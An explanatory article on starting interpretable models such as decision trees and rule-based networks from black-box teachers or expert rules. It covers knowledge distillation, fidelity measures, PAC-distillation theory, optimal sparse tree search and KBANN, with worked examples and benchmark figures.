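# Starting an interpretable model from a black-box network or an existing rule set

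## Teachers, students and the ways knowledge passes between them

A machine learning model is a function that takes a description of a case, such as an image or a loan application, and returns a class or a number. With a black-box model, people can see the predictions but cannot follow how the model computes them. Most deep neural networks are black boxes, and so are large ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models. An interpretable model is one that people can understand by reading its structure, such as a small decision tree or a short list of if-then rules. Engineers usually fit an interpretable model to data from scratch, but they can also start from the knowledge in a trained black box or a set of written rules.

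The network trained to recognise handwritten digits in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) is a small example of a black box. It passes the 784 pixel values of an image through two layers of 1,200 units each, using about 2.4 million numerical weights, and outputs a score for each of the ten digits. It misclassified 67 of the 10,000 standard test images. Anyone with the file can print all the weights, but the printout would not help them see why the network classified a particular 4 as a 9.

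Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a complete interpretable model in four lines. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are male and aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 input factors. Rudin calls COMPAS a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and suspects that it would be quite readable if published. A method that needs only a model's answers can be used whether the model is secret or too complex to understand.

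A model's form does not by itself make it readable, since a person cannot follow a tree with ten thousand leaves. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists trees, rules and linear models as the forms researchers generally accept as interpretable, and notes that many authors use size (the depth of the tree, the number of rules) as a proxy for how hard a model is to understand.

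A head start is also attractive because finding the rule list or tree that best balances few errors against few conditions is computationally hard, while fitting a large network is routine by comparison. Some readable models are hard to train for other reasons. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) studies networks built from logical operations such as AND and OR, in which the training signal fades as it travels back through the layers. If a black box has already found the pattern, it seems wasteful to make the readable model find it again. Written rules can also supply experience that a small dataset lacks. Sometimes the goal is only to explain the model already in use.

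The teacher is the model that supplies the knowledge, and the student is the interpretable model that receives it. In a warm start, training begins from parameters, structure or search limits that already contain knowledge, rather than from random or empty ones.

### Four routes

Rules can be written directly into a model's parameters. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes a system that converts a user's decision tree into a neural network with the same layout. Each test in the tree, such as "x₁ is at least 5", becomes a pair of neurons, one for true and one for false. A neuron in a later layer represents a path through the tree, which is a chain of ANDs. If a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and subtracts 1.5, the total is positive only when both inputs are 1. Subtracting 0.5 instead makes the neuron compute OR. The conversion is exact, so the network gives the same answers as the tree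 before any training. Training can then correct the rules, but every correction also moves the weights away from values that were chosen deliberately. Knowledge-based neural networks used much the same construction in the 1990s.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs and does not require access to the teacher's internals. An engineer runs the teacher on a collection of inputs, records the outputs, and fits the student to them. The inputs don't need labels, because the teacher's outputs serve as the targets. They also don't have to come from the teacher's training data. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, 2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to evolve sets of logical rules that reproduce a neural network's classifications, rewarding concise sets, and shows that the method can work without the network's training data. The student usually matches the teacher only approximately.

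A teacher can also narrow the search for a student model without supplying its training labels. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (McTavish, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) speeds up algorithms that search for the provably best small tree. These algorithms must consider every threshold at which a numerical feature might split the data. On one Dutch dataset on reoffending, nine features produced 53,890 candidate yes-or-no questions. The method first trains an ensemble of trees and keeps only the thresholds the ensemble uses, dropping the least important until the ensemble's accuracy falls. It also caps the depth of the tree. For each subset of cases, it uses the ensemble's error to estimate the lowest error any tree could reach, and stops searching that subset once a subtree does as well. Run times typically fell by a factor of ten to a hundred. The tree is still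 fitted to the true labels, so it isn't trained to copy the teacher's mistakes, but a poor teacher still does harm by removing useful thresholds or ending the search too soon.

The remaining methods use the teacher's internal state. A trained image network converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, before choosing a class. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) keep the part that computes these features and replace the final classifier. For a concept such as "stripes", they collect pictures with and without stripes and find the direction in feature space that separates them. Each new picture then gets a score for every concept, and a simple linear model classifies it from those scores. People can read the new classifier, but the part that computes the features stays as opaque as before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable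 circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) connect an ordinary dense language model to a separate one in which most weights are zero, so that people can trace its connections. The sparse model reuses no part of the dense one. Small learned maps called "bridges" translate the internal state of each model into that of the other at each layer. Training rewards accurate translation, as well as matching the dense model's output when a computation starts in one network and crosses to the other.

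### The distillation loss

When the student is a model that gradient descent can train, distillation has a standard formula. For one training case, the quantity to minimise is

L = α T² KL(p, q) + (1 − α) CE(q₁, y)

Both models produce a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities: the probability of class i is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all classes j. The number T is the temperature, and T = 1 gives a model's ordinary probabilities. In the formula, p is the teacher's set of probabilities at temperature T, called the soft labels, and q is the student's set at the same temperature. KL(p, q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of p_i ln(p_i / q_i), which is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they become more different. The correct class is y, and q₁ is the student's set of probabilities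 at temperature 1. CE is cross-entropy, here minus the logarithm of the probability of y in q₁. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts relative to the correct answer.

Soft labels add information about the wrong answers. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good network is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 6, 2 and 0. The soft labels then depend on temperature as follows.

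| Temperature | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |
| 20 | 0.391 | 0.320 | 0.289 |

At temperature 1, the soft label is close to a plain "BMW". If an untrained student gives each of the three classes a probability of one third, training on the correct answer alone raises its BMW logit and lowers the other two. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit has magnitude 0.67 for BMW and 0.33 each for garbage truck and carrot. Soft labels at temperature 1 barely change these magnitudes, to 0.65, 0.32 and 0.33. At temperature 4, with the factor T² included, they are 1.18, 0.41 and 0.77. Training now pushes the carrot logit down almost twice as hard as the garbage truck logit, so the student learns from the teacher that "garbage truck" is a more plausible wrong answer than "carrot".

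The same example shows why the loss includes the factor T². Gradients from soft labels shrink roughly as 1/T², so without the factor the pull towards BMW at temperature 4 would be 0.07, against 0.67 from the correct answer. Changing the temperature would then also change the balance that α is meant to set.

Raising the temperature does not always improve distillation. Hinton and colleagues showed that at very high temperatures distillation amounts to matching the teacher's logits directly, including the very low ones, which may be mostly noise. When they shrank the digit student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. Suh and Jha tried 25 combinations of α and T on each of their datasets and found no pattern that held across datasets. The teacher's confidence also matters. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context*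 (2022) notes that when a teacher is too accurate and too confident, its soft labels begin to resemble hard ones, which removes the reason for using them.

In the classic demonstration of distillation, Hinton and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 800 units to recognise digits. It made 146 test errors when trained on correct labels alone, and 74 when they added a large network's soft labels. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the plain network had no other protection against overfitting. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. They removed every 3 from the student's training images, and after they adjusted the student's built-in bias against that class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Its only information about 3s came from the probabilities the teacher assigned to that class for images of other digits. Neither network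 is interpretable, and these results don't show whether a short rule list could represent such fine distinctions. Gradient descent cannot train an ordinary decision tree on the distillation loss, but other methods can fit the tree to the same soft labels.

### Replacing a model and explaining one

A student may replace its teacher. Suh and Jha discard theirs once training ends, and from then on only the student's accuracy on real cases counts. If it departs from the teacher and is right, so much the better. Or the student may explain a teacher that stays in use, as when a bank keeps its network and shows an auditor a small tree that approximates it. Here a departure is a fault even when the student is right, because the auditor wants to know about the network that makes the decisions. What matters is faithfulness, meaning how far the explanation reflects the way the original model reaches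 its outputs. (Rudin objects to this second use altogether in high-stakes decisions.)

The usual measurement is fidelity: the share of inputs on which student and teacher give the same output. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) gives the formula for classification as

F = (1/n) Σ 1[teacher's class for input i = student's class for input i]

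where n is the number of inputs and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Accuracy has the same form with the true class in the teacher's place. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists 34 works that evaluate explanations by comparing the two models' outputs in some such way.

With two classes, fidelity and the teacher's accuracy limit the student's accuracy to a range. Suppose the teacher is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the student agrees with it on 950. Each of the 50 disagreements turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. The student gets 850 cases right if all 50 fall on cases the teacher got right, and 950 if all 50 fall among the teacher's 100 mistakes. In general, for teacher accuracy a and fidelity f, both measured on the same cases, the student's accuracy lies between |a + f − 1| and 1 − |a − f|. With a = 0.90 and f = 0.95 that is 0.85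 to 0.95, so a student with high fidelity may be clearly worse than its teacher or clearly better. With more than two classes the upper limit still holds, but a student that disagrees with a wrong answer may give another wrong one.

For models that predict a number, researchers often measure fidelity with R², the share of variation in one set of values that another accounts for, instead of the share of matches. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear student to the network's predictions. The student matched the network with an R² of 0.92 but reached only 0.67 against the actual costs. A linear model fitted directly to the data predicted those costs better, with an R² of 0.78. Fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested. On California house prices, Eshbaugh's linear student had a fidelity of about 0.65 in the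 middle range of incomes, where training took place, and 0.29 in the poorest tenth.

Two models can give similar answers while differing considerably in which evidence produced them. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured how well one model's confidence in "yes" predicted another's, and deleted sentences one at a time to see how each deletion affected each model's answer. For the typical pair, the squared correlation was 0.72 for confidence and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. None of these models was built as a student of another, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the gap would be after distillation.

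### What "faster" can mean

The claim that a teacher speeds up training can mean at least three things. The student may need fewer examples, which Hinton and colleagues expected of soft labels because each one carries more information than a single class label. The student may need fewer parameter updates, either because a warm start puts it closer to its final parameters or because steadier gradients allow larger steps. Or the total training time, including the teacher's, may be shorter. A method can improve one of these without improving another. For example, halving the student's updates doesn't reduce the total time if training the teacher takes longer than the time saved.

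Suh and Jha report a case where using a teacher reduced the total time. On a large dataset of census incomes, finding and training a good logic network without a teacher took about 13 hours and gave 82.64% accuracy. With a teacher, they skipped the search for a configuration, picked a deliberately oversized one, and reached 82.60% in about 3 hours, including five minutes to train the teacher. This was one run on one dataset, and most of the saving came from skipping the search. They did not report results for the same oversized network trained without a teacher, so it is impossible to tell how much the teacher contributed.

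The computing power needed to train the teacher can determine whether distillation is better than ordinary training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports a large set of experiments on language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Ordinary training was the better use of computing power when a teacher had to be trained for a single student. Distillation was better when the teacher already existed or had other uses, but only up to an amount of computing power that grew with the size of the student. The students were language models no more readable than their teachers, but the same reasoning applies to interpretable students. It favours distillation in the most common situation in interpretability, where an organisation already has the black box and wants a model it can read.

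### Kinds of evidence

Researchers support claims about such transfers with proofs, controlled comparisons and measurements of agreement, which can establish different things. A proof can guarantee how close a student will come to its teacher, or how many queries to the teacher that takes, under assumptions that real data may not meet. Testing whether transfer speeds up training or improves the final model requires training the same kind of student with and without the transferred knowledge, because a distilled student's score means little without that comparison. Measurements of agreement show only how faithfully the student reproduces the teacher on the inputs tested.

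Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires interventions, in which an experimenter changes part of a model's internal state and observes whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. When Gao and colleagues froze every unit of a sparse network except the few in a circuit they had identified, the network still performed its task. When they disabled only those few, performance collapsed. Case studies in hospitals, courts and banks come closest to the conditions in which people would rely on a readable model, but they are the hardest to generalise from because each usually concerns one dataset and one teacher.

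## What has been proved about copying a black box into a tree

The best small tree isn't easy to find, even with unlimited labels from a teacher model. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) asked when copying a trained model takes less work than learning the same thing from examples.

### Copying compared with learning

The theory adapts PAC learning, a standard definition of learnability from the 1980s (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). In PAC learning, an algorithm receives random inputs with their correct labels and must output a model that is probably close to the truth. In PAC-distillation, it receives the inputs and the entire source model f, including its weights. It must output a model g from a chosen target class, such as small decision trees. The error of g is the probability that it disagrees with f on a new input,

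error(g) = P[g(x) ≠ f(x)]

which is one minus the fidelity. An algorithm (ε, δ)-distills one class of models into another if, for every source model in the first class and every distribution of inputs, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Distillation can't be harder than learning, since the algorithm could always label the inputs with the black box and then learn from them. Sometimes it is much easier. For example, a network might have 100 yes-or-no inputs but an output that depends on only five of them. Finding those five from noisy examples seems to require checking most groups of five, and researchers conjecture that the work grows as 100⁵. An algorithm that can query the network can instead start with two inputs that get different outputs and repeatedly halve the set of features on which they differ, keeping a pair whose outputs still differ. This isolates a feature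 that matters after about seven queries. Repeating the search finds the others, and 32 more queries give the output for every combination of the five.

The number of inputs needed can also be small. Suppose the target class always contains models that match the source arbitrarily closely, and the possible inputs can be listed one by one. Boix-Adserà proves that ln(1/δ)/ε unlabelled inputs are then enough to reach error ε with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, 300 inputs are enough, however rich the two classes are. The algorithm already knows the source model f, so it needs the inputs only to learn which cases are common. But the theorem gives no bound on the time needed to find the copy, which is the main difficulty with trees. Even with unlimited queries to the network, finding the smallest matching tree is NP-hard, so every known method can become impractically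 slow in the worst case.

### Reading a tree out of a network's activations

Boix-Adserà avoids this obstacle by looking inside the network. Let φ(x) be the list of activations of all m internal neurons on input x. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that important intermediate results are weighted sums of these activations. For a decision tree, the intermediate results are the ANDs along each path from the root, whether or not the path reaches a leaf. For each of these ANDs there must be a list of weights w, of length at most τ, such that

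w · φ(x) = 1 if x satisfies every condition on the path, and 0 otherwise.

The limit on the length of w keeps the assumption from being too easy to satisfy. With arbitrarily large weights, even a faint trace of almost any AND might count as a representation. The limit also bounds how many different ANDs a network can represent at once, and the algorithm's speed depends on that bound.

Suppose a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has learned a tree that outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. The tree has depth two and four leaves.

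The algorithm first tests each of the 200 single conditions (x₁, not-x₁, x₂ and so on) with a linear probe. For each condition, it draws random inputs, labels them 1 if they satisfy the condition and 0 if they don't, and fits a weighted sum of the activations to the labels. If the squared error stays high, it drops the condition. By assumption, x₁ and not-x₁ pass, and suppose that nothing else does. The algorithm then extends each of these two with one more condition on any of the other 99 inputs, which gives 396 pairs. An exhaustive search would consider 19,800. For a deeper tree, the algorithm would probe the 396 pairs and extend those that pass.

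The second stage assembles the tree. It scores each candidate AND by taking the share of all inputs that satisfy it and get a 1 from the network, then subtracting the share that satisfy it and get a 0. If every input is equally likely, "x₁ and x₂" scores 0.25, because it covers a quarter of the inputs and the network outputs 1 on all of them. "x₁ and not-x₂" scores −0.25, and the two leaves under not-x₁ score 0.25 and −0.25. The sign of each leaf's score determines its label, and the tree's total value is the sum of the scores' absolute values. This total equals 2 × fidelity − 1. In this example it is 1, so the tree matches the network on every input. A tree that tested x₇ instead of x₂ would have two leaves with scores of zero, a total of 0.5 and a fidelity of 75%. The algorithm builds the best tree from the bottom up, storing the best subtree of each size below each candidate AND, so it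 doesn't have to list every possible tree.

For a tree of depth r over d inputs, the running time is polynomial in d, 2ʳ, τ, the number of neurons, and the size of the activations. When all inputs are equally likely, the factor 2ʳ disappears. By contrast, learning such a tree from random examples is conjectured to take time that grows roughly as dʳ.

Boix-Adserà tested a simplified version on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 inputs. It kept the k best-fitting ANDs at each depth instead of using a fixed cut-off. With k = 50, it recovered all five trees of depth three exactly, after probing 1.4% of the possible ANDs. At depth five with k = 10, the extracted trees agreed with their networks on 69% to 81% of inputs. With k = 1,000, four of the five trees were exact and the fifth agreed with its network on 97% of inputs, after about 540,000 probes, or 0.02% of the possible ANDs.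 These results support the assumption for networks that have learned a tree. The experiments did not train any trees directly on the examples, so they do not show how much this method saves over learning from scratch.

If the assumption is false, the search can permanently lose a branch. Suppose the probe in the example rejects x₁ and not-x₁ and keeps only x₂ and not-x₂. Every pair the algorithm then considers contains x₂, so it never tries "not-x₁ and x₃", and the best tree it can build has a fidelity of 75%. Raising τ may admit the missing conditions, but it also admits more irrelevant ones, and the bound on their number grows with τ².

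Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, obtained less encouraging results on a harder task. Their networks had learned computations in which small decision trees update every node of a six-node graph over six rounds. For trees of depth three, the networks were perfectly accurate, but linear probes for the intermediate results had an average test error of 0.33. If that figure is a mean squared error, as the way they trained the probes suggests, always guessing one half would have done better, with an error of 0.25. For trees of depth two, the extracted models were only about 75% accurate, even after the algorithm had probed every candidate. Shortcuts in the assembly stage may explain some of the lost accuracy, so the failure of the assumption may not be the only cause.

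Checking a finished tree requires no assumptions about the network's internals. A standard inequality shows that about 4,600 fresh inputs are enough to estimate any finished tree's fidelity to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) proves a related bound on the number of examples needed when the extracted tree doesn't fit all of its training examples, and applies the approach to gender bias in classifiers built on BERT, an early language model. Such bounds can be used to certify a tree, but they don't provide a way to find a good one.

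### When the splits settle down

Most people fit a distilled tree with an ordinary greedy algorithm, which picks the best-looking split, divides the data and repeats. A different random sample of inputs may give a different tree. Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, studied when this variation disappears.

The convergence proof holds the teacher fixed and lets the number n of teacher-labelled inputs grow. A split converges if, for any margin, the probability that the greedy choice on n inputs misses the single best split by more than that margin goes to zero as n increases. The proof assumes that there is exactly one best split, that the inputs are drawn uniformly over their whole range, and that the algorithm is greedy. It covers numerical and categorical features, and teachers that predict either numbers or classes.

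If a bank shows an auditor a tree with income at the root, the auditor will conclude that income matters most to the network. But if a tree built from a second sample of the same network has age at the root, that conclusion came from the sampling. Errors near the root also spread downwards, because a small shift in the first threshold changes which inputs reach the second split. That split may then move further or switch to another feature.

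Lu and Lee therefore redraw the data many times at each node. They record how often each feature wins and how its threshold varies when it does. Their algorithm then chooses the most common result. Readers can also use the two records to judge which parts of the tree to trust. A root feature that wins in 98% of samples is more trustworthy than one that wins in 55%.

The assumption of a single best split fails in the depth-two example. Knowing x₁ alone doesn't help predict the output, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of x₁. Either x₂ or x₃ alone predicts the output correctly 75% of the time, so a greedy algorithm will start with x₂ on some samples and x₃ on others, however many inputs it draws. Lu and Lee call this split oscillation and consider it rare and harmless because tied splits are equally good. That is true by the splitting criterion, but a reader who sees x₂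 at the root will form a different picture of the network from one who sees x₃. Near-ties are likely to be more common than exact ties. With a near-tie, the algorithm still converges, but the number of inputs it needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two splits' scores.

Uniform sampling includes combinations of features that never occur together in real cases, so the tree partly describes how the teacher behaves on inputs nobody will give it. Lu and Lee report that uniform sampling works well with fewer than about 20 numerical features. Their theorems don't cover retraining the teacher on new data, which could change every split.

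### The best tree and three guesses from an ensemble

Convergence guarantees a stable greedy tree, which need not be a good one. In the example, a greedy tree limited to depth two never exceeds 75% fidelity, even with infinite data, because it does not split on x₁ at the root. Without the depth limit it becomes exact, but needs six leaves instead of four. Greedy methods have dominated since the early 1980s. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019) introduced what it describes as the first practical algorithm for finding optimal trees over yes-or-no features.

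Such algorithms minimise an objective that combines errors and size:

R(tree) = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

With λ = 0.001, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects more than one case in a thousand. A full tree of depth three has seven splits, and 134 candidate questions can fill them in nearly 800 trillion ways. Algorithms that find the optimal tree avoid checking most of these by calculating a lower bound on the objective that any subtree could reach for each subset of cases. If the bounds for the two halves of a split add up to more than the value of a tree already found, the algorithm discards the split. But the bounds often start at values that only a nearly perfect subtree could reach, and raising them takes most of the running time.

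McTavish and colleagues use a boosted ensemble, which adds up the votes of many shallow trees, to make guesses about thresholds, depth and errors that shorten the search for a single tree. For the guess about depth, they prove that trees of depth 11 are, as a class, at least as flexible as ensembles of ten depth-three trees, and that depth 15 is enough to match ensembles of a hundred such trees. These depths are far too large to be practical, and the main experiments use limits of five or less, so the ensemble contributes little to the guess about depth.

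The guess about errors raises the lower limits from which the search starts. Suppose a subset contains 1,000 of 10,000 training cases and the ensemble misclassifies 200 of them. With λ = 0.001, the guessed lower limit is 200/10,000 + 0.001 = 0.021, compared with 0.001 without the guess. The guess is wrong only where the ensemble misclassifies cases that the best tree would have got right. With 100 such cases among the 10,000, the objective is at most 0.01 worse than the best possible.

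Together, guessed thresholds and guessed error limits come with a guarantee:

R(tree found) ≤ training error of the ensemble + λ × H

Here H is the number of leaves in the smallest single tree that matches the predictions of the reduced ensemble (refitted on the remaining thresholds) on the training data. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to build that tree. If the ensemble's training error is 0.30, λ is 0.001 and H is 40, the minimum objective is at most 0.34. If the tree that achieves this minimum has ten leaves, its training error is at most 0.33. The guarantee applies only to training data. It also requires a depth limit large enough to allow the matching tree, and a limit of five may be too small.

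McTavish and colleagues tested the guesses with GOSDT, a search algorithm that minimises the objective above. The table gives average times at a depth limit of five, with 30 minutes and about 125 GB of memory available. Training the ensemble usually added little time. The COMPAS, Broward and Netherlands datasets cover reoffending, FICO covers loan defaults, and the last two cover coupon use.

| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | No guessed thresholds or limits | Guessed thresholds | Guessed thresholds and error limits | Test accuracy with both |
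|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 134 | over 30 min | 35 s | 26 s | 68.1% |
| Broward | 1,954 | 588 | out of memory | 1.7 s | 0.3 s | 60.3% |
| FICO | 10,459 | 1,917 | out of memory | 48 s | 9.6 s | 71.2% |
| Netherlands | 20,000 | 53,890 | out of memory | 214 s | 124 s | 71.3% |
| Takeaway | 2,280 | 87 | over 30 min | 119 s | 46 s | 74.5% |
| Restaurant | 2,653 | 87 | over 30 min | 175 s | 97 s | 75.7% |

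Most of the gain comes from the thresholds. The guesses also improved some of the final trees, but only because the search without guesses ran out of time. On COMPAS, the best tree that search had found after 30 minutes was 65.7% accurate on test cases, compared with 68.1% for the tree found with guesses. Given unlimited time, the search without guesses would reach an objective on the training data at least as low as the search with them.

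The choice of teacher affects both how long the search takes and how good the resulting trees are. The FICO result used an ensemble of 40 trees with one split each. An ensemble of 30 trees of depth two supplied more thresholds, and the search did not finish in half an hour. The best tree it had found by then was 71.5% accurate. A teacher can also be too simple. On a synthetic dataset of 100 points in two spirals, an ensemble of one-split trees was only 75% accurate, and trees found with its help could have a worse balance of size and accuracy than trees found without it.

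### SPLIT: speed from a different source

A later method gets much of its speed without using a teacher for information about errors. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, examined large collections of near-optimal trees and found that their lower splits tend to be the ones a greedy algorithm would choose, so greedy choices do harm mainly near the root. Their algorithm, SPLIT, tries every combination of splits down to a chosen "lookahead" depth and assumes greedy splits below it. After choosing the top of the tree, it replaces the greedy parts with optimal subtrees.

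A lookahead of one split is enough to solve the depth-two example. The algorithm tries x₁ at the root, uses the greedy method to split each half, and gets x₂ on one side and x₃ on the other, with no errors. Babbar and colleagues prove that on some data SPLIT is almost always right while a greedy tree is barely better than chance. The gap is usually smaller on real data. They cite earlier comparisons that found an average gap of one to two percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, with gaps of up to ten on some datasets.

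For trees of depth five, the best lookahead depth is two, and the theoretical saving over a full search grows with at least the square of the number of features. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, repeatedly applies a lookahead of one split. For a fixed depth, its running time is proportional to the number of cases times the square of the number of features. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT about one, with similar results on test data.

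COMPAS, Netherlands and FICO (under the name HELOC) appear in both papers. For single trees on these datasets, Babbar and colleagues plot time against a test loss that includes the penalty for leaves. They use other penalties and time limits, so their times can't be compared directly with those in the table above. Compared with their baseline, the version of GOSDT from McTavish and colleagues, SPLIT and LicketySPLIT reached similar losses and were often more than 100 times faster when the tree needed many leaves. For very small trees on COMPAS and Netherlands, every method finished in about a second and SPLIT was sometimes slower.

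SPLIT still uses a teacher to some extent. It needs yes-or-no features, and in their experiments Babbar and colleagues took the thresholds from a reference ensemble, as McTavish and colleagues had done. SPLIT makes the guess about errors less necessary, but that guess had contributed the smaller part of the speed-up. No result here shows how SPLIT would perform on all 53,890 features of the Netherlands data.

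The same work includes an extension called RESPLIT, which searches for all the trees whose objective is within a small margin of the best. On the FICO data, with a margin of 0.01, it returned 542 trees in one run, 528 of which met the condition. Because hundreds of trees do nearly as well as the best one, a reader who sees only the best tree may mistake its root split for a fact about the data. Computing such sets repeatedly, to measure which features matter across all good trees, took RESPLIT 337 seconds on FICO, compared with 5,564 for the earlier method. On Netherlands the times were 216 and 4,255 seconds, and on COMPAS 18 and 152.

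### Networks that no small tree can match

All these guarantees are strongest when a small tree can match the teacher. Boix-Adserà's main theorem assumes that the network already computes the same function as a small tree. McTavish and colleagues' guarantee doesn't, but it weakens as the matching tree grows. With λ = 0.001 and a thousand leaves, the penalty alone is 1, so the bound is trivial. Lu and Lee's splits can converge to a tree that describes the teacher badly. Boix-Adserà also considers the weaker goal of finding the best available tree, however poor. For some pairs of model classes, even this needs a number of inputs proportional to the number of possible inputs, and for others no finite number is enough.

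Some simple computations can't be expressed as a small decision tree. Le and Weber give the example of checking whether two nodes in a graph are connected directly or through one other node. A program can do this with a short loop over the possible intermediate nodes. A decision tree tests one connection at a time, and it must find a missing link on every possible route before it can return "no". In a graph of 30 nodes, there are 28 routes through an intermediate node, and either of the two links on each route could be the missing one. Each of these 2²⁸ combinations needs its own leaf, so the tree needs at least 268 million leaves. A network could learn this task perfectly, but the equivalent tree would be too large for anyone to read.

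Le and Weber prove that, under a similar linear assumption, an algorithm can solve this problem by distilling such a network into a different kind of student, a loop that applies a small decision tree at every node of the graph. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of nodes, so the proof is useful only for small graphs of a fixed size.

Boix-Adserà considers decision trees and very small circuits "almost certainly insufficient" for distilling large language models, because the models memorise far more than such trees and circuits can store. His suggested alternatives include distilling into a readable circuit with access to a large memory, and distilling only a model's upper layers while leaving the lower ones unchanged.

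## Classifiers started from hand-written rules

Experts can often write down roughly correct rules long before anyone has enough data to train a good classifier. In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin developed KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), a method that starts training from such rules. It converts a rule set into a neural network that gives the same answers, then trains the network on examples. Training makes the network hard to read, so they also developed a method for converting it back into rules.

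### From rules to weights

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) converts rules much as *Editable XAI* converts a tree. Each conclusion becomes a unit, which adds up the weights of its true conditions and subtracts a threshold. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), then converts the result s into an output between 0 and 1, which is above one half when s is positive and below it when s is negative.

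A condition that must be true gets a weight of 4, and a condition that must be false gets −4. The threshold of an AND rule is 4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of conditions that must be true. For the rule "A if B and C and not D", P is 2, so the weights are 4, 4 and −4, and the threshold is 6.

| B | C | D | Weights minus threshold | Output of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | 8 − 6 = 2 | 0.88 |
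| true | true | true | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
| true | false | false | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
| false | false | false | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0.002 |

The other four combinations also give negative totals, so A is active only when the rule applies.

If several rules lead to the same conclusion, the unit acts as an OR, with a threshold of 2. Each rule also needs its own unit. Suppose Y follows from conditions 1, 2 and 3 together, or from 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. If all seven fed directly into Y, any threshold low enough for 1, 2 and 3 to activate Y would also let it be activated by a mixture such as 1, 3, 4 and 7, which satisfies neither rule.

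Towell and Shavlik chose the value 4 by experiment. A larger value gives sharper outputs but probably makes the rules harder to correct. With weights of 10, unit A would output 0.993 instead of 0.88 when the rule applies, but a small change in its input would change the output only about one-sixteenth as much.

So far the network can only reproduce the rules' answers. KBANN therefore adds inputs for features that an expert considers relevant but the rules leave out, and links every unit to all the units in the layer below. The new links start with weights close to zero, so they don't change the answers at first. If A also depends on E, training can strengthen the link from E until it works as an extra condition.

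A network built from rules starts with outputs near 0 or 1 even where the rules are wrong, which can stall training. With the usual squared error, the correction to an output unit is its error multiplied by the slope of the logistic function. If a unit outputs 0.99 where the right answer is 0, the slope is about 0.01, so the correction is about a hundredth of the error. Towell and Shavlik used cross-entropy instead, which cancels the slope and leaves a correction of 0.99. In their experience, this made training faster and the networks more accurate on new cases.

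### Two tests on DNA

A promoter is a short stretch of DNA before the start of a gene, where the enzyme that copies the gene attaches. The promoter dataset contains 106 bacterial sequences of 57 letters each, half of them promoters. Fourteen rules from the biological literature require certain letters in two contact regions, about 10 and 35 letters before the gene, and a suitable conformation, or twist, in the DNA. The rules are so strict that they recognise none of the 53 promoters, so their accuracy is 50%.

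In the main test, the researchers trained on 105 sequences, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every sequence. *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier, 1987), the public record of the dataset, lists 4 errors for KBANN, 8 for an ordinary network with random starting weights, 12 for a technique from the biological literature, and 19 for a decision-tree learner. In a later version of the test, Towell and Shavlik trained each network with eleven orderings of the examples and ten sets of starting weights, and KBANN again came first. Repeated training reduces the noise from ordering and starting weights, but not the noise from having only 106 sequences.

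The advantage was much larger with few training examples. Towell and Shavlik set aside 26 sequences for testing and trained on growing subsets of the other 80. On small subsets, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. With all 80, it was about four points lower. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50.

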